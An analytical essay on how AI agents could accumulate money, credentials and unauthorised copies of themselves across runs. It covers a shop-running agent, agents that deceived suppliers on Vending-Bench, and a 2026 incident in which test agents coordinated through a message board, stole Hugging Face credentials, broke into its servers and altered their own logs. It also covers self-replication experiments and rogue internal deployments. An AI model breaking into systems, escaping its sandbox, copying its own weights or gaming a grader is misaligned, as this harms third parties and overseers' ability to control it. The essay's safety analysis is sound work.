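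The shop's history was too long for the context window, so the agent kept notes, which could be wrong. On 31 March 2025 it invented a conversation with a non-existent Andon Labs employee, and by the next morning it was promising to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer. It seems to have recovered after it realised the date was 1 April. It wrote in its notes that Anthropic's security team had explained the whole thing as a joke, at a meeting that never happened. Anthropic does not know what set off the confusion or exactly how it ended. A false note can help an agent recover as well as confuse it, which makes it harder to predict what a chain of runs will do.

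By December 2025, the business's loss-making weeks had largely disappeared, according to Anthropic's second report on *Project Vend* (2025). Anthropic had moved Claudius to newer models (Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5), given it software to track customers and costs, and opened machines in New York and London. The most useful change was a rule that made Claudius look up costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. Someone other than Claudius had written that rule and made sure the agent followed it each time.

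Anthropic also made a second agent, named Seymour Cash, the shop's chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. The two agents sometimes chatted all night about eternal transcendence. Anthropic suspects the shop made money despite Cash, since both agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many of the same weaknesses.

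Claudius still needed plenty of help. It nearly signed a contract to buy onions at a fixed future price, which a 1958 US law forbids, until an employee pointed this out. When a customer reported shoplifting, it tried to hire that customer as a security guard for less than California's minimum wage. During a vote on what to name the chief-executive agent, one employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had backed a colleague's suggestion. Claudius believed this, confused naming the chief executive with choosing one, and announced that the colleague had won the job. Anthropic had to restore control. Claudius also had to check with a person before buying any stock, because Anthropic gave it no payment interface.

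Journalists at the Wall Street Journal tested an installation in their newsroom, where the agent started with $1,000. According to Futurism, it ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke.

### A year of trading in simulation

Vending-Bench, which Andon Labs built before the real shop opened, gives a model a simulated vending-machine business. Andon Labs' original 2025 paper on it described runs that collapsed after a model misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order. Models rarely recovered from these collapses, which had no clear connection to when the context window filled up, so a bigger window alone would probably not have prevented them.

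The current version, Vending-Bench 2, adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. According to Epoch AI, which tracks AI benchmarks, each model runs the business for a simulated year five times, and its score is the average amount of money left at the end. TechFeed reports that one run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, during which the model processes 60 to 100 million tokens (word fragments). That is far more than a context window holds, so the model again has to rely on notes and summaries.

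| Model | Date of result | Average balance after a simulated year, from $500 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | February 2026 | just under $5,500 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | just over $8,000 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | $11,182 |
| Andon Labs' estimate for a strong human strategy | | about $63,000 |

Futurism and TechFeed report the models' scores, and Epoch AI reports the human estimate. Opus 5 reached 18% of that estimate, a respectable result compared with the first Claudius. But the models trail humans by much more here than on tasks with a clear right answer.

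The progress has not been smooth either. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that this model earned less than its predecessors and behaved better. Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview had all deceived others to increase their profits, whereas Andon Labs found no deception by Opus 4.8, though it still joined price cartels. Opus 5 then set the record. In a competitive version of the test, where several models trade in the same place, it finished second with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes it inventing bids from suppliers, breaking agreements with rival agents and ignoring complaints that called for refunds. (The article attributes the $11,182 to the competitive test, but TechFeed's fuller account shows that it came from the version without rivals.)

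Some of the simulated profit may therefore come from conduct that a real business could not get away with for a year. A customer who never receives a refund can call the bank, leave a bad review or sue, and a cheated supplier can stop delivering. These reactions take weeks, so they matter much less to an agent that wants money by the end of the day than to one that needs the shop to keep running for months.

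### Why the shop needs many runs

In a simulated year, the next day starts as soon as the model finishes the current one. In the real shop, the model had to wait for customers to write, for deliveries that took days, and for staff who came by periodically to fill the refrigerator. The whole month could still count as a single episode, since Anthropic describes one instance running for a long time and nobody ended the task. But someone had to keep the harness open for that month and provide the notes. Most agents get runs of minutes or hours, and at that length running the shop would take multiple episodes, however capable the model.

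The shop also needed much more setup than the thefts. Anthropic and Andon Labs supplied the premises, the opening balance, a payment account, customers curious enough to buy from an AI, and people to carry the boxes. An agent without this help would have to find a landlord and open a bank account, probably through a person with a legal identity.

The shop is also evidence about the stable-goals premise. Claudius did not have to remember its aim, because its instructions told it to make a profit, yet it kept giving up profit to please whoever was writing to it. Anthropic attributes this habit to the model's training as a helpful assistant. An agent running a business for a secret purpose would find it harder to keep to its aim, since no operator would be repeating that purpose to it and every friendly customer would pull it back towards its ordinary behaviour. But a model that held the purpose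 in its weights, as Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*, would not depend on reminders. Better models with stricter procedures have also largely stopped giving the discounts, so the weakness looks more like a limitation of 2025 systems than a permanent obstacle.

### Taking, keeping and using money

A thief who empties a smart contract still has to keep the proceeds and find a way to spend them on whatever is needed. The benchmarks don't measure either task.

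Whoever has the secret key to a blockchain account controls what is in it. If an agent steals from a smart contract into an account it created, and its run ends before it stores the key anywhere, the victims permanently lose their money and nobody gains it. To keep the proceeds, the agent must save the key, a short string of characters, where a later run or a willing person will find it.

The thief also has to keep others from recovering the money. Anyone can follow stolen funds from account to account on a public ledger. The companies that issue dollar-backed tokens can freeze them, and exchanges that turn cryptocurrency into bank money generally check identities and can block a suspicious deposit. Transactions on the ledger are normally final, but in 2016 most of the Ethereum community agreed to rewrite the record to undo one very large theft.

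Stolen money can still be seized after the thieves have held it for years. In August 2016 thieves took about 120,000 bitcoin from the exchange Bitfinex. More than five years later, most of it had not been spent. In February 2022 the US Justice Department seized about 94,000 bitcoin, then worth about $3.6 billion, and charged a New York couple with conspiring to launder the stolen funds. These thieves were human and had years to plan. An agent would face the same investigators and exchanges, and waiting would take far more runs than the theft.

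An agent can get around part of this problem without evasion. The theft benchmarks count only profit in the blockchain's own currency or in tokens that automatic exchanges on the chain will price, so a first conversion often takes place within the run. Some sellers, including some server rental companies, accept cryptocurrency directly, so an agent that wants only what they offer doesn't need a bank. The OpenAI model is the extreme case, since it could pay its fee in exactly what it had taken.

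| Task | What must be in place | Waiting and upkeep | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rob a smart contract | Currency for fees, sometimes capital, and a contract with a flaw | None | Needs groundwork |
| Keep the proceeds | A place to store the key | A later run or person must find the key; investigators may trace the money | Multi-episode |
| Spend them directly as cryptocurrency | The key, and a seller who accepts it | Usually minutes | Needs groundwork |
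| Turn a large sum into bank money | An account in someone's name | Identity checks, reviews and possible freezing | Multi-episode |
| Earn money from a shop | Premises, stock, a payment account and people | Constant | Multi-episode |

Agents with access to a user's money can also make purchases that bind the user, or lose the money by mistake in a bad trade or transfer, but neither gives the agent funds of its own.

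### The sums against the scenarios

How much money an agent would need depends heavily on the takeover scenario. The smallest purchase in Anthropic's list of pathways is computing power for an escaped copy. Suppose a rented server with eight AI chips costs $24 an hour and one server can run the model. The $3,694 from the two flaws in the fresh contracts would pay for a little over six days, and the $218 profit left after GPT-5's costs would pay for nine hours. Opus 5's profit from a simulated year of trading, $10,682, would last about 19 days. A large model might need several servers, which would shorten these times in proportion.

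Mythos Preview's $35 million would rent a thousand such servers for two months. But that sum depends on the contracts still holding the money they held when thieves found them, and on the agent knowing which contracts are flawed. The $3,694 comes from contracts not yet robbed, so it is the better guide to what a thief could have expected, although it dates from October 2025 and models have improved greatly since. The real figure for a strong model today is very uncertain. It also depends on luck, because one rich contract can be worth more than hundreds of ordinary ones.

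Real sales have not brought in large sums either. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports just over $14,000 in total sales, before costs, from seven vending machines. A shop earns its income over months, so an agent can earn faster only by opening more shops, each of which needs its own premises and people.

The AIs in *AI 2027* don't need this money, because OpenBrain pays for the computers that run Agent-4's 300,000 copies, and governments later spend trillions of dollars on factories that the AIs have advised them to build. Smart contracts hold a little over $100 billion in total, which would cover only a fraction of that spending, and people would presumably shut down an AI that tried to steal it all. A plan on that scale depends on budgets that other people control, which the AIs gain through months of persuasion. Stolen cryptocurrency is more useful to an agent with a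 smaller aim, such as renting a server for a week or paying a stranger to run an errand.

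## Getting credentials: the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

An agent can steal funds from a flawed smart contract without logging in, but most other systems admit only users with credentials, such as a password, a key or an access token (a string of characters that a program uses instead of a password). Whoever holds a credential can usually use it until it expires or its owner revokes it. A later run can therefore use a credential that an earlier run stole, as long as the earlier run left it where the later one can find it.

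In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing obtained credentials for Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and broke into its servers without being told to. The intrusion took several days and hundreds of separate runs, so it is unusually good evidence of how a chain of episodes can form without a human planner.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises the longer technical report that OpenAI published the same day, 26 August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an independent account alongside them, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, after examining about 1,300 transcripts during six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Most of the transcripts were so long that the three had to leave much of the reading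 to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the intrusion. These agents made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading, so many of the figures are estimates. OpenAI could also remove non-public details from the text.

### The first message board, May to July

On 12 May, during a training run, an agent needed a file it couldn't reach. It left a note in a store of software packages that many of OpenAI's test machines shared, asking others to upload the file if they found it. The next day other agents found notes like this and added their own, and the store gradually became a message board. OpenAI found that such exchanges often begin when one agent writes a note as a reminder to itself and others find it.

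An internal team saw an agent using the board in late May. On 27 June, on-call staff linked some suspicious network activity to it and advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July, heavy use by the agents crashed the store. OpenAI brought a rebuilt store online on 6 July, and the rebuild erased every message. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the outage did not know about the board or what it meant.

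OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and the runs that Wijk and colleagues later examined began at about 21:00 UTC. By the next afternoon, agents were writing to one another again on a new message board. That night, an agent that did not know about this board started another, which became the main one. Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there.

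In *AI 2027*, locking the shared memory of Agent-4's copies is a turning point, because the copies can no longer keep their stories consistent. Erasing the real board had a much weaker effect. The agents lost their notes and needed a new route to the internet because OpenAI had closed the old one, but they were cooperating again in less than a day. OpenAI attributes this partly to training. The research model behind most of the intrusion had trained during the weeks when the first board existed, and training had in some cases rewarded improvised communication. Even without the notes, the model's weights made a stuck agent likely to look for other agents and leave them a message.

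### From a request to a break-in

The runs were attempts at ExploitGym, a test in which an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use it to retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI started tens of thousands of runs, some with budgets large enough for several days of work. It left out many of the safeguards in its products to measure the models' full ability. About 95% of the agents in the intrusion ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

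On the morning of 9 July, the founder of the main board noticed a restricted Hugging Face dataset containing another model's attempts at a similar test, and asked whether anyone had credentials. Some agents began to look. At about 09:40 the next day, an agent that went by 38148c found working credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed on the internet, and posted them at once. (Wijk and colleagues mention two, whereas OpenAI counts 14.)

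For the rest of 10 July, agents also asked dataset owners for access. A few got approval and others heard nothing. Early on 11 July, 38148c got a Hugging Face server to reveal data stored on it, and many agents then used the same method to download private datasets without approval. Just after 16:00 that day, an agent called JAN183411 ran its own commands on one of the servers. Less than 13 hours later, the agents had administrator-level control in several clusters, which are groups of servers that run as one system. On 12 and 13 July they collected credentials for databases, staff messaging and source code, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July.

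The agents got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet, and in about 7% of the transcripts they tampered with their own logs on a small scale.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous agent system. The company had seen only its own side of the attack and did not know which model was behind it. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own tests on 20 July, almost ten weeks after the first note.

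noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) gives Hugging Face's count of the attackers' actions on each day:

| Date | Actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving OpenAI's test environment |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Looking for a way in |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Spreading between servers |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Reaching the internal network and source code |
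| 13 July | 1,130 | Taking data and keeping access |

About 44% of the work took place on 11 July. The least active full day before that was 10 July, when the agents had credentials but had not yet found a way to use them against the servers.

### What a single run could do

| Step | How long it took | Who completed it | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a working credential | About 26 hours after the request | One run | Single-episode |
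| Get secrets out of a server | Another 19 hours | The same run | Needs groundwork |
| Run commands on a server | Another 11 to 12 hours | One run, while hundreds tried | Needs groundwork |
| Spread to several clusters | Under 13 hours | Several runs | Needs groundwork; one long run might manage it |
| Hold on to the access | About two and a half days | Many runs | Multi-episode |

Finding the credentials is the clearest single-episode step in the incident. ExploitGym's agents had no authorised internet access, but an agent in ordinary use often does, and the search needed no account or money. The work was short once the right agent took it up. No one had to approve anything, and the credentials stayed valid after 38148c posted them. However, the request went unanswered for 26 hours while other agents looked, so one success doesn't mean that a typical run would have found anything.

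The next step depended on those credentials. Agent 38148c had obtained them itself, and its two discoveries came nineteen hours apart, which shows that a single run with a large budget can build on its own work over a long period. Any other agent using the credentials on the board was relying on another agent's work. Within hours of each discovery, agents that could not have made the discovery themselves were repeating it.

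OpenAI attributes the main chain of compromises to an instance of the research model, while Wijk and colleagues trace the first steps to two different agents. Getting from 38148c's credentials to control of several clusters took less than two days, and some of the runs lasted longer than that. But this doesn't show that one run could have carried out the whole attack, because hundreds of agents were exploring its many dead ends at once. A single agent would have had to try them in turn, so the same attack might have taken it weeks or stopped at the first obstacle.

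About 700 agents took part, but far fewer may have been enough. Many repeated one another's work or got in one another's way. One complained on the board that another agent's programs were blocking its queue and that the other agent had ignored its requests to pause.

Keeping access was harder than gaining it. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*, the attackers spent about two and a half days inside and rebuilt their access whenever defenders closed a path. On 13 July the remaining agents found that their credentials had stopped working. One thought the error message meant the service was overloaded and decided to wait, and another told the board that the route no longer worked. The stolen credentials had lasted three days, which is long for a single run but very short compared with the plans in most takeover scenarios.

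### Dossiers, assignments and requests

About 1,200 agents used the main board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. These agents were a small minority of the runs OpenAI had started. Those that found the board used it to hand over work in several ways.

The most complete handover took place on 9 July. The board's founder had spent hours on a task it judged impossible, and its budget was running down. A new agent with the same task and a far larger budget asked for the founder's notes. The founder posted its findings and current projects, so the newcomer could skip a line of inquiry the founder had already covered. Because the two runs overlapped, the founder could still answer questions.

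This successor became the main organiser. During its active periods it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and the recipients often passed parts of the work on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work from it, directly or through others. It played only a minor part in the Hugging Face attack, which began with the founder's request and had other organisers.

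Requests needed less structure. An agent could ask a question and move on, as the founder did when it asked for credentials, and an agent it had never dealt with could answer a day later. Agents also took over maintenance from one another. One team had made a single agent responsible for keeping a shared file in place, but the file did not depend on any single run staying alive. When the file disappeared and the responsible agent did not respond, another agent looked up how the group had handled a similar case, announced a countdown, received no objections and restored the file from its own copy. The first agent later returned and thanked it.

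The board also helped agents that lost part of their memory. The virtual machines sometimes reset without warning and returned an agent to an earlier state, but its messages stayed on the board. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it was looking at messages it did not remember sending.

These arrangements were often unreliable. Agents could announce a plan and invite objections, but one allowed only about 40 seconds for replies. Anyone could post under any name. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally impersonated another, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically. At least one then acted on a signed message, apparently without checking the signature. In a long plan, a false message could be hard to correct once the run that posted it has ended, much as Claudius's invented meeting stayed in its notes.

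### What the agents could not have done alone

Wijk and colleagues judged that the agents on the board reached milestones that even very long-lived single agents of similar ability probably could not have reached. They were referring to the projects for cheating on ExploitGym, which took up most of the board's traffic before the attack, not to the break-in. They cautioned that the agents had not found a general way to cheat by 13 July, and that without further experiments it is hard to tell how much the cooperation helped the agents and how much it distracted them.

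Some of the cheating projects could not be done in a single run of any length. An agent's run ends when it submits its answer, so it can never watch the grading. To learn about the grader, the group needed agents to submit and leave something behind that would report to the board. The information was useless to the agent that produced it. Other experiments risked crashing the agent that ran them. Recruiters on the board looked for agents whose budgets had almost run out, since those had the least to lose, and pressured reluctant ones.

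One agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated over such an experiment, but others urged it on. It concluded that its own chances were probably close to zero anyway, so the sacrifice was rational. An agent in that position can advance the work even if its own run ends immediately, as long as others are there to use the result.

### After the coordinators stopped

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment. All eleven agents that Wijk and colleagues ranked as the most important coordinators of the Hugging Face attack stopped then or a little earlier. The cause is unknown, but Wijk and colleagues think some outside process ended the runs, because the agents had not been discussing an approaching deadline.

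Activity on the board fell sharply, but the intrusion continued for more than a day. According to OpenAI's table of events, the most damaging work on source code and staff messaging came after the stop, as did the collection of credentials from servers in four regions. Hugging Face counted about half as many actions on 12 July as on the day before. The surviving agents had the credentials, tools and instructions on the board, so they could continue with less help from coordinators. An intrusion that depended on one agent's memory would probably have ended.

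It is unclear how long it could have run like that, because Hugging Face ended the test a day later. The stop had removed agents that were good at choosing what to do next, and the remaining agents may have been finishing work already under way.

A clearer example of one run building on another came on 19 July. Agents in a separate test run used a different internal model, which OpenAI had trained differently in its final stages. They found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the shared store six days before, used them to regain administrator access to the store, and then reached parts of OpenAI's own research systems. That same day, an alert about unusual account activity led OpenAI to discover the whole incident.

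The earlier agents had not arranged this handover. Nobody had to remember the plan for those six days, and the new agents did not need to share the old ones' purpose, since the keys would have worked for any purpose. Their motive probably came from the same source as before, because OpenAI linked the activity to ExploitGym runs. The old runs supplied the means. What earlier runs leave in shared storage is therefore dangerous for defenders even if no run has a lasting aim.

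### Why the agents did it, and why a few refused

The agents were trying to pass ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 included 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks may be impossible to solve in the intended way, though OpenAI had not meant to give agents such tasks. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they worked within an episode.

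Within hours of starting the main board, agents had found how to produce answers that the test would have accepted. They held back because they had read a published description of ExploitGym and thought the grader would also check how an agent had obtained its answer. OpenAI's version didn't check this. The agents broke into Hugging Face mostly to learn about a safeguard that didn't exist, and the break-in didn't raise their scores.

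Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify why 100 agents joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 showed interest in the grader and 89 hoped to find solutions or other agents' attempts. Only 25 were following an assignment, and 21 wanted to help other agents. The categories overlap, and the investigators did not check the classifications closely, but the results suggest that most agents independently had the same reasons for joining.

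Anthropic's April report described two routes from context-dependent misalignment to coordination, and both appeared here. A hard or impossible task gave many agents the same reason to cheat, and the board exposed later agents to the early agents' ideas.

There is also direct evidence that the behaviour depended on context. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks out-of-scope systems during ExploitGym. This tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. That doesn't rule out a more general disposition, since OpenAI also found that cheating and probing had become more common during the research model's training. Either way, a serious intrusion could happen even if the model had the aim in only some runs.

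Most agents that wrote about the ethics of the attack recognised that it was outside their task. One argued for continuing: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began joined the attack.

A few agents refused. One called the access that others had gained to Hugging Face's servers clearly unethical and said it would not take part. Another kept using stolen credentials but decided not to delete or restart machines, since that could do real harm. The agent that had found the Hugging Face credentials, or one using the same name, vetoed a plan to send a polite email to a dataset's owner, saying it would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get access). The agent that had proposed the email obeyed. None of the agents in the transcripts warned a human, though between three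 and six considered it, and some said they had no way to reach anyone.

An agent could also lose its scruples within a run. OpenAI describes an agent that stopped because the people who set its task had not authorised it to attack Hugging Face. Another agent then posted a message telling it to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. Laboratory tests can better measure how readily agents adopt goals from other agents, but this exchange shows that it can happen in minutes when the message looks like an instruction.

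### A campaign with people in between

In November 2025, Anthropic reported an earlier kind of chain, an espionage campaign it had detected in mid-September. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation.

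Human operators provided what the message board provided in July 2026, and more. They chose the targets, decided when to move from exploring a network to breaking into it, and approved the use of stolen credentials and the removal of data. Claude kept written records, which let operators resume work after an interruption or pass it to colleagues. Because the operators' aim did not depend on what happened in any one run, they could start another session with the same target the next day if one ended or went wrong.

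People also corrected errors. Claude sometimes reported credentials that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its claims. In the Hugging Face intrusion, agents tested credentials themselves and reproduced one another's techniques before relying on them. This worked reasonably well for claims a computer could check, but much less well for judgments such as whether a plan made sense, since hundreds of agents accepted the mistaken belief about the grader.

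The two cases suggest different ways to stop an attack. In 2025 the attackers could easily recover from losing one of Claude's runs as long as they could open another account, so Anthropic had to ban their accounts and warn the targets. In July 2026 no outsider was using the agents for its own purposes, so OpenAI could remove their motive by ending the ExploitGym runs on 20 July. Because ending the runs would not have removed what the agents had left behind, OpenAI also disabled 311 repositories they had used for messages, deleted 22 administrator accounts they had created, and later shut down the models.

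## Running unauthorised copies: replication tests and risk reports

Every agent in the July intrusion depended on computers that OpenAI controlled. If an agent had started a working copy of itself somewhere else, ending the test runs would not have stopped the copy. Many takeover scenarios include this step because a copy outside its owner's control is free of the limits of a single run. It can wait weeks for a bank or a person to respond, and it can start further copies.

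### The parts of the step

A copy of an agent consists of a model's weights, a harness and instructions, running on a computer with enough AI chips. To create a lasting copy, an agent has to obtain the weights (or access to a model that is already running), find computing power, start the copy, and keep it running and paid for.

| Part | Time needed | What must be in place | Upkeep | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
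| Get the weights of an open model | Usually minutes | Nothing beyond an internet connection and storage | None | Single-episode |
| Get the weights of a closed model | Hours or longer | Access to the systems that hold them | None once copied | Needs groundwork |
| Rent computing power | Minutes, or days if the seller checks identity | Money and an account | Regular payment | Needs groundwork |
| Start the copy | Under an hour in tests | Weights and chips | None | Needs groundwork |
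| Keep the copy running | No end point | Income, or a server whose owner doesn't notice | Constant | Multi-episode |

Developers of open models publish the weights for anyone to download, but companies such as Anthropic keep theirs secret. According to Anthropic's April report, its models' weights run to several terabytes, and the company limits how fast data can leave its sensitive systems. Even without that limit, two terabytes would take almost four and a half hours to transfer over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. A second employee must approve requests for access to the weights, so an agent that followed the normal procedure would have to wait for a person.

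Once copied, however, the weights need no upkeep. Anthropic points out that a leak would raise the risk of misuse even if the escaped model never managed to run itself, because criminals could steal the weights from a less secure server. A single episode could therefore do lasting harm at this stage, with other people carrying out the later steps.

An agent inside a company could run a copy without duplicating the weights, by starting a program that uses special privileges to send requests to the model the company already runs. This is much easier to set up than a copy with its own weights, but the company can end it by cancelling those privileges.

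Unlike a payment or a stolen password, a running copy can maintain itself. If it can pay its own server bills, the original agent only has to start it with enough money for the first few days.

### From separate tasks to a complete chain

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published RepliBench in 2025 to measure these abilities. Its 20 families of tasks covered obtaining resources, getting model weights out, installing a model on new computers, and persisting there. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o did well at obtaining computing power but had mixed results in other areas.

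These scores overstate what one run could do. They use pass@10, which counts a task as solved if at least one of ten attempts succeeds. An agent that succeeds in a fraction p of its attempts has a pass@10 score of 1 − (1 − p)^10, which reaches 50% when p is about 7%. RepliBench also tested the parts separately. An agent with a 50% chance on each of four parts would complete all four in a row about 6% of the time.

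In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still described combining such abilities in sequence, over long periods and in the real world, as beyond current systems. By May, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research had combined several of them in a laboratory. Their agent had to break into a server with one deliberate, simple weakness, install a model and a harness there, and get the new copy to answer a request. The Qwen models copied themselves, while the Claude and GPT models copied an open model, Qwen3.5-122B, because they run only on computers that their developers control.

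| Model | What it copied | Runs that refused | Success rate in the other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 43 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 4 of 40 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 3 of 50 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 46 of 82 | 33% |
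| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 77 of 124 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 11 of 59 | 33% |

Opus 4 gained full control of the server in every run but seldom got the copy working. Over the following nine months, the Claude models improved almost entirely by getting better at installation, a long series of small technical tasks in which one failure stops the copy from working.

Opus 4.6 completed the whole task in one session. The Qwen models were more likely to run out of context, so the agent that broke in started a second agent with a fresh context and passed it the login and its instructions. About 60% of the Qwen3.5-122B runs that had taken control of the server failed around this handover, before the second agent had found the model files.

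A successful copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make. Air and colleagues also started Qwen3.6-27B once on a machine in Canada and then left it alone. In 2 hours and 41 minutes, it produced a chain of three copies on servers in the United States, Finland and India, each set up by the one before. They ended the experiment while the last copy could still continue.

The chain is impressive, but such chains could easily break. Qwen3.5-122B's success rate fell from 19% for the first copy to 9% for the second and 6% for the third, perhaps partly because the servers had different weaknesses. A line of copies dies out unless each copy makes, on average, at least one successor before somebody shuts it down. At a 6% success rate, a copy needs about 17 attempts, which would take roughly 8 to 17 hours if failures take as long as successes. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect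 an intrusion, so even this weak model might survive if it could find 17 suitable servers.

Air and colleagues told the agent which server to attack, and the servers had none of the defences that a real company would normally use. Each server also needed AI chips with enough memory, which few servers on the internet have. The researchers think finding such servers would probably be the main obstacle outside the laboratory, but they did not test this. The experiment therefore shows that a single run can start a copy once it has a target, but gives little idea of how often a run could find one.

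*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) graded 19 studies by how well they measured what they set out to measure. It rated the evidence for autonomous replication as "speculative" because the two replication studies it assessed pointed in opposite directions. That rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of replication. The review covers models released up to mid-2025, before the jump from 16% to 81%, so it is a poor guide to what models can do now.

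### Whether the copy would share the aim

Every agent in the three-continent chain had the same aim because each one sent the next a copy of the original instructions. Without those instructions, each new agent would have been an ordinary Qwen model that did nothing until prompted.

This matters for context-bound misalignment. If an agent turns harmful after reading something unusual and then copies its weights to another server, the copy has not read that text and would probably behave as the model normally does. Anthropic made a similar point in April. It expected that a worrying escape would need one unusual trigger to start it and another to make the newly independent model cooperate. An agent could supply the second trigger by passing on its own context, just as the Qwen agents passed on their prompt, but it would have to do so deliberately.

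An aim that comes from training is copied along with the weights. In a 2024 experiment that Air and colleagues cite, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents stating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. When they gave it an opportunity to copy its weights out, it did so in 35 to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a comparison group. A copy of that model would have kept what the documents taught it, and probably the inclination to copy its weights out.

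Most of the evidence about why models would replicate comes from staged tests. The AI Security Institute saw no models try to replicate spontaneously in its tests, even though its measure of their ability to do so rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that more than half of the models they tested tried to replicate when they were running a service under pressure and had a group of servers available. Anthropic likewise thought that the most likely cause of an escape by Mythos Preview would be an extreme attempt to get round an obstacle in a task. A copy made for that reason might have no purpose once the task was over, but it might be left running.

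Copies also don't always follow instructions. In the Palisade tests, copies at the second stage refused none of 114 requests to attack the next server, but those at the third stage refused 327 of 421. The instructions varied between runs, so the wording may explain the difference. Still, a plan that relies on a chain of copies can fail if one of them refuses.

### Paying for a copy

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) defines its title term as an AI system that can pay for and extend its own operation without human involvement, and argues that such systems are a near-term possibility. Small models have lowered the cost of running one. Air and colleagues put the cost of a chip that can run Qwen3.6-27B at $1 to $2 an hour, or about $730 to $1,460 a month. The two chips for Qwen3.5-122B cost $5 to $8 an hour.

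At the lower price, the $3,694 that agents could have taken from flawed smart contracts in October 2025 would pay to run the smaller model for about five months. Claude Opus 5 earned $10,682 in a simulated year of trading, or about $1.22 an hour. That would just cover the cheapest chip, but Claude Opus 5 could not run on such a chip. Models that are cheap to run are weaker and would probably earn less.

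An agent that has broken into a server doesn't pay to use it, but the owner may try to remove the agent. To keep running, the agent then has to find another server before it loses the current one. In the Hugging Face intrusion, hundreds of agents working together kept their access for about two and a half days while defenders tried to remove them. A lone copy on a neglected server might last much longer, since nobody would be looking for it.

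### Small rogue deployments inside AI companies

An agent that stays on its developer's machines does not need to steal its weights or rent computers. METR examined this possibility in its Frontier Risk Report, which covers 16 February to 16 March 2026. The report defines a rogue deployment as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and to private information about how the companies used and supervised the models.

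METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. In a later progress report, METR specified that the agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant size from an active investigation by the company, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

Under the four questions, starting an unauthorised copy is a step that needs groundwork, which AI companies supply every day. An agent that writes and runs code for one of them already has computing power, a harness and some permissions. Launching another agent is a short task, and some agents do it as part of their job. Keeping the copy running is harder because the owner of the machines can look for it and turn it off. AI chips are also scarce, and Anthropic expects that many of its employees could notice someone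 using them without a good reason.

A rogue deployment inside the company would also face new safeguards as the company added them. In April, Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview probably could not act coherently and covertly over several months. An escaped copy would avoid these safeguards but would have to find its own chips and money. An agent with a short-lived aim would find it much easier to stay inside, where it could use the deployment immediately.

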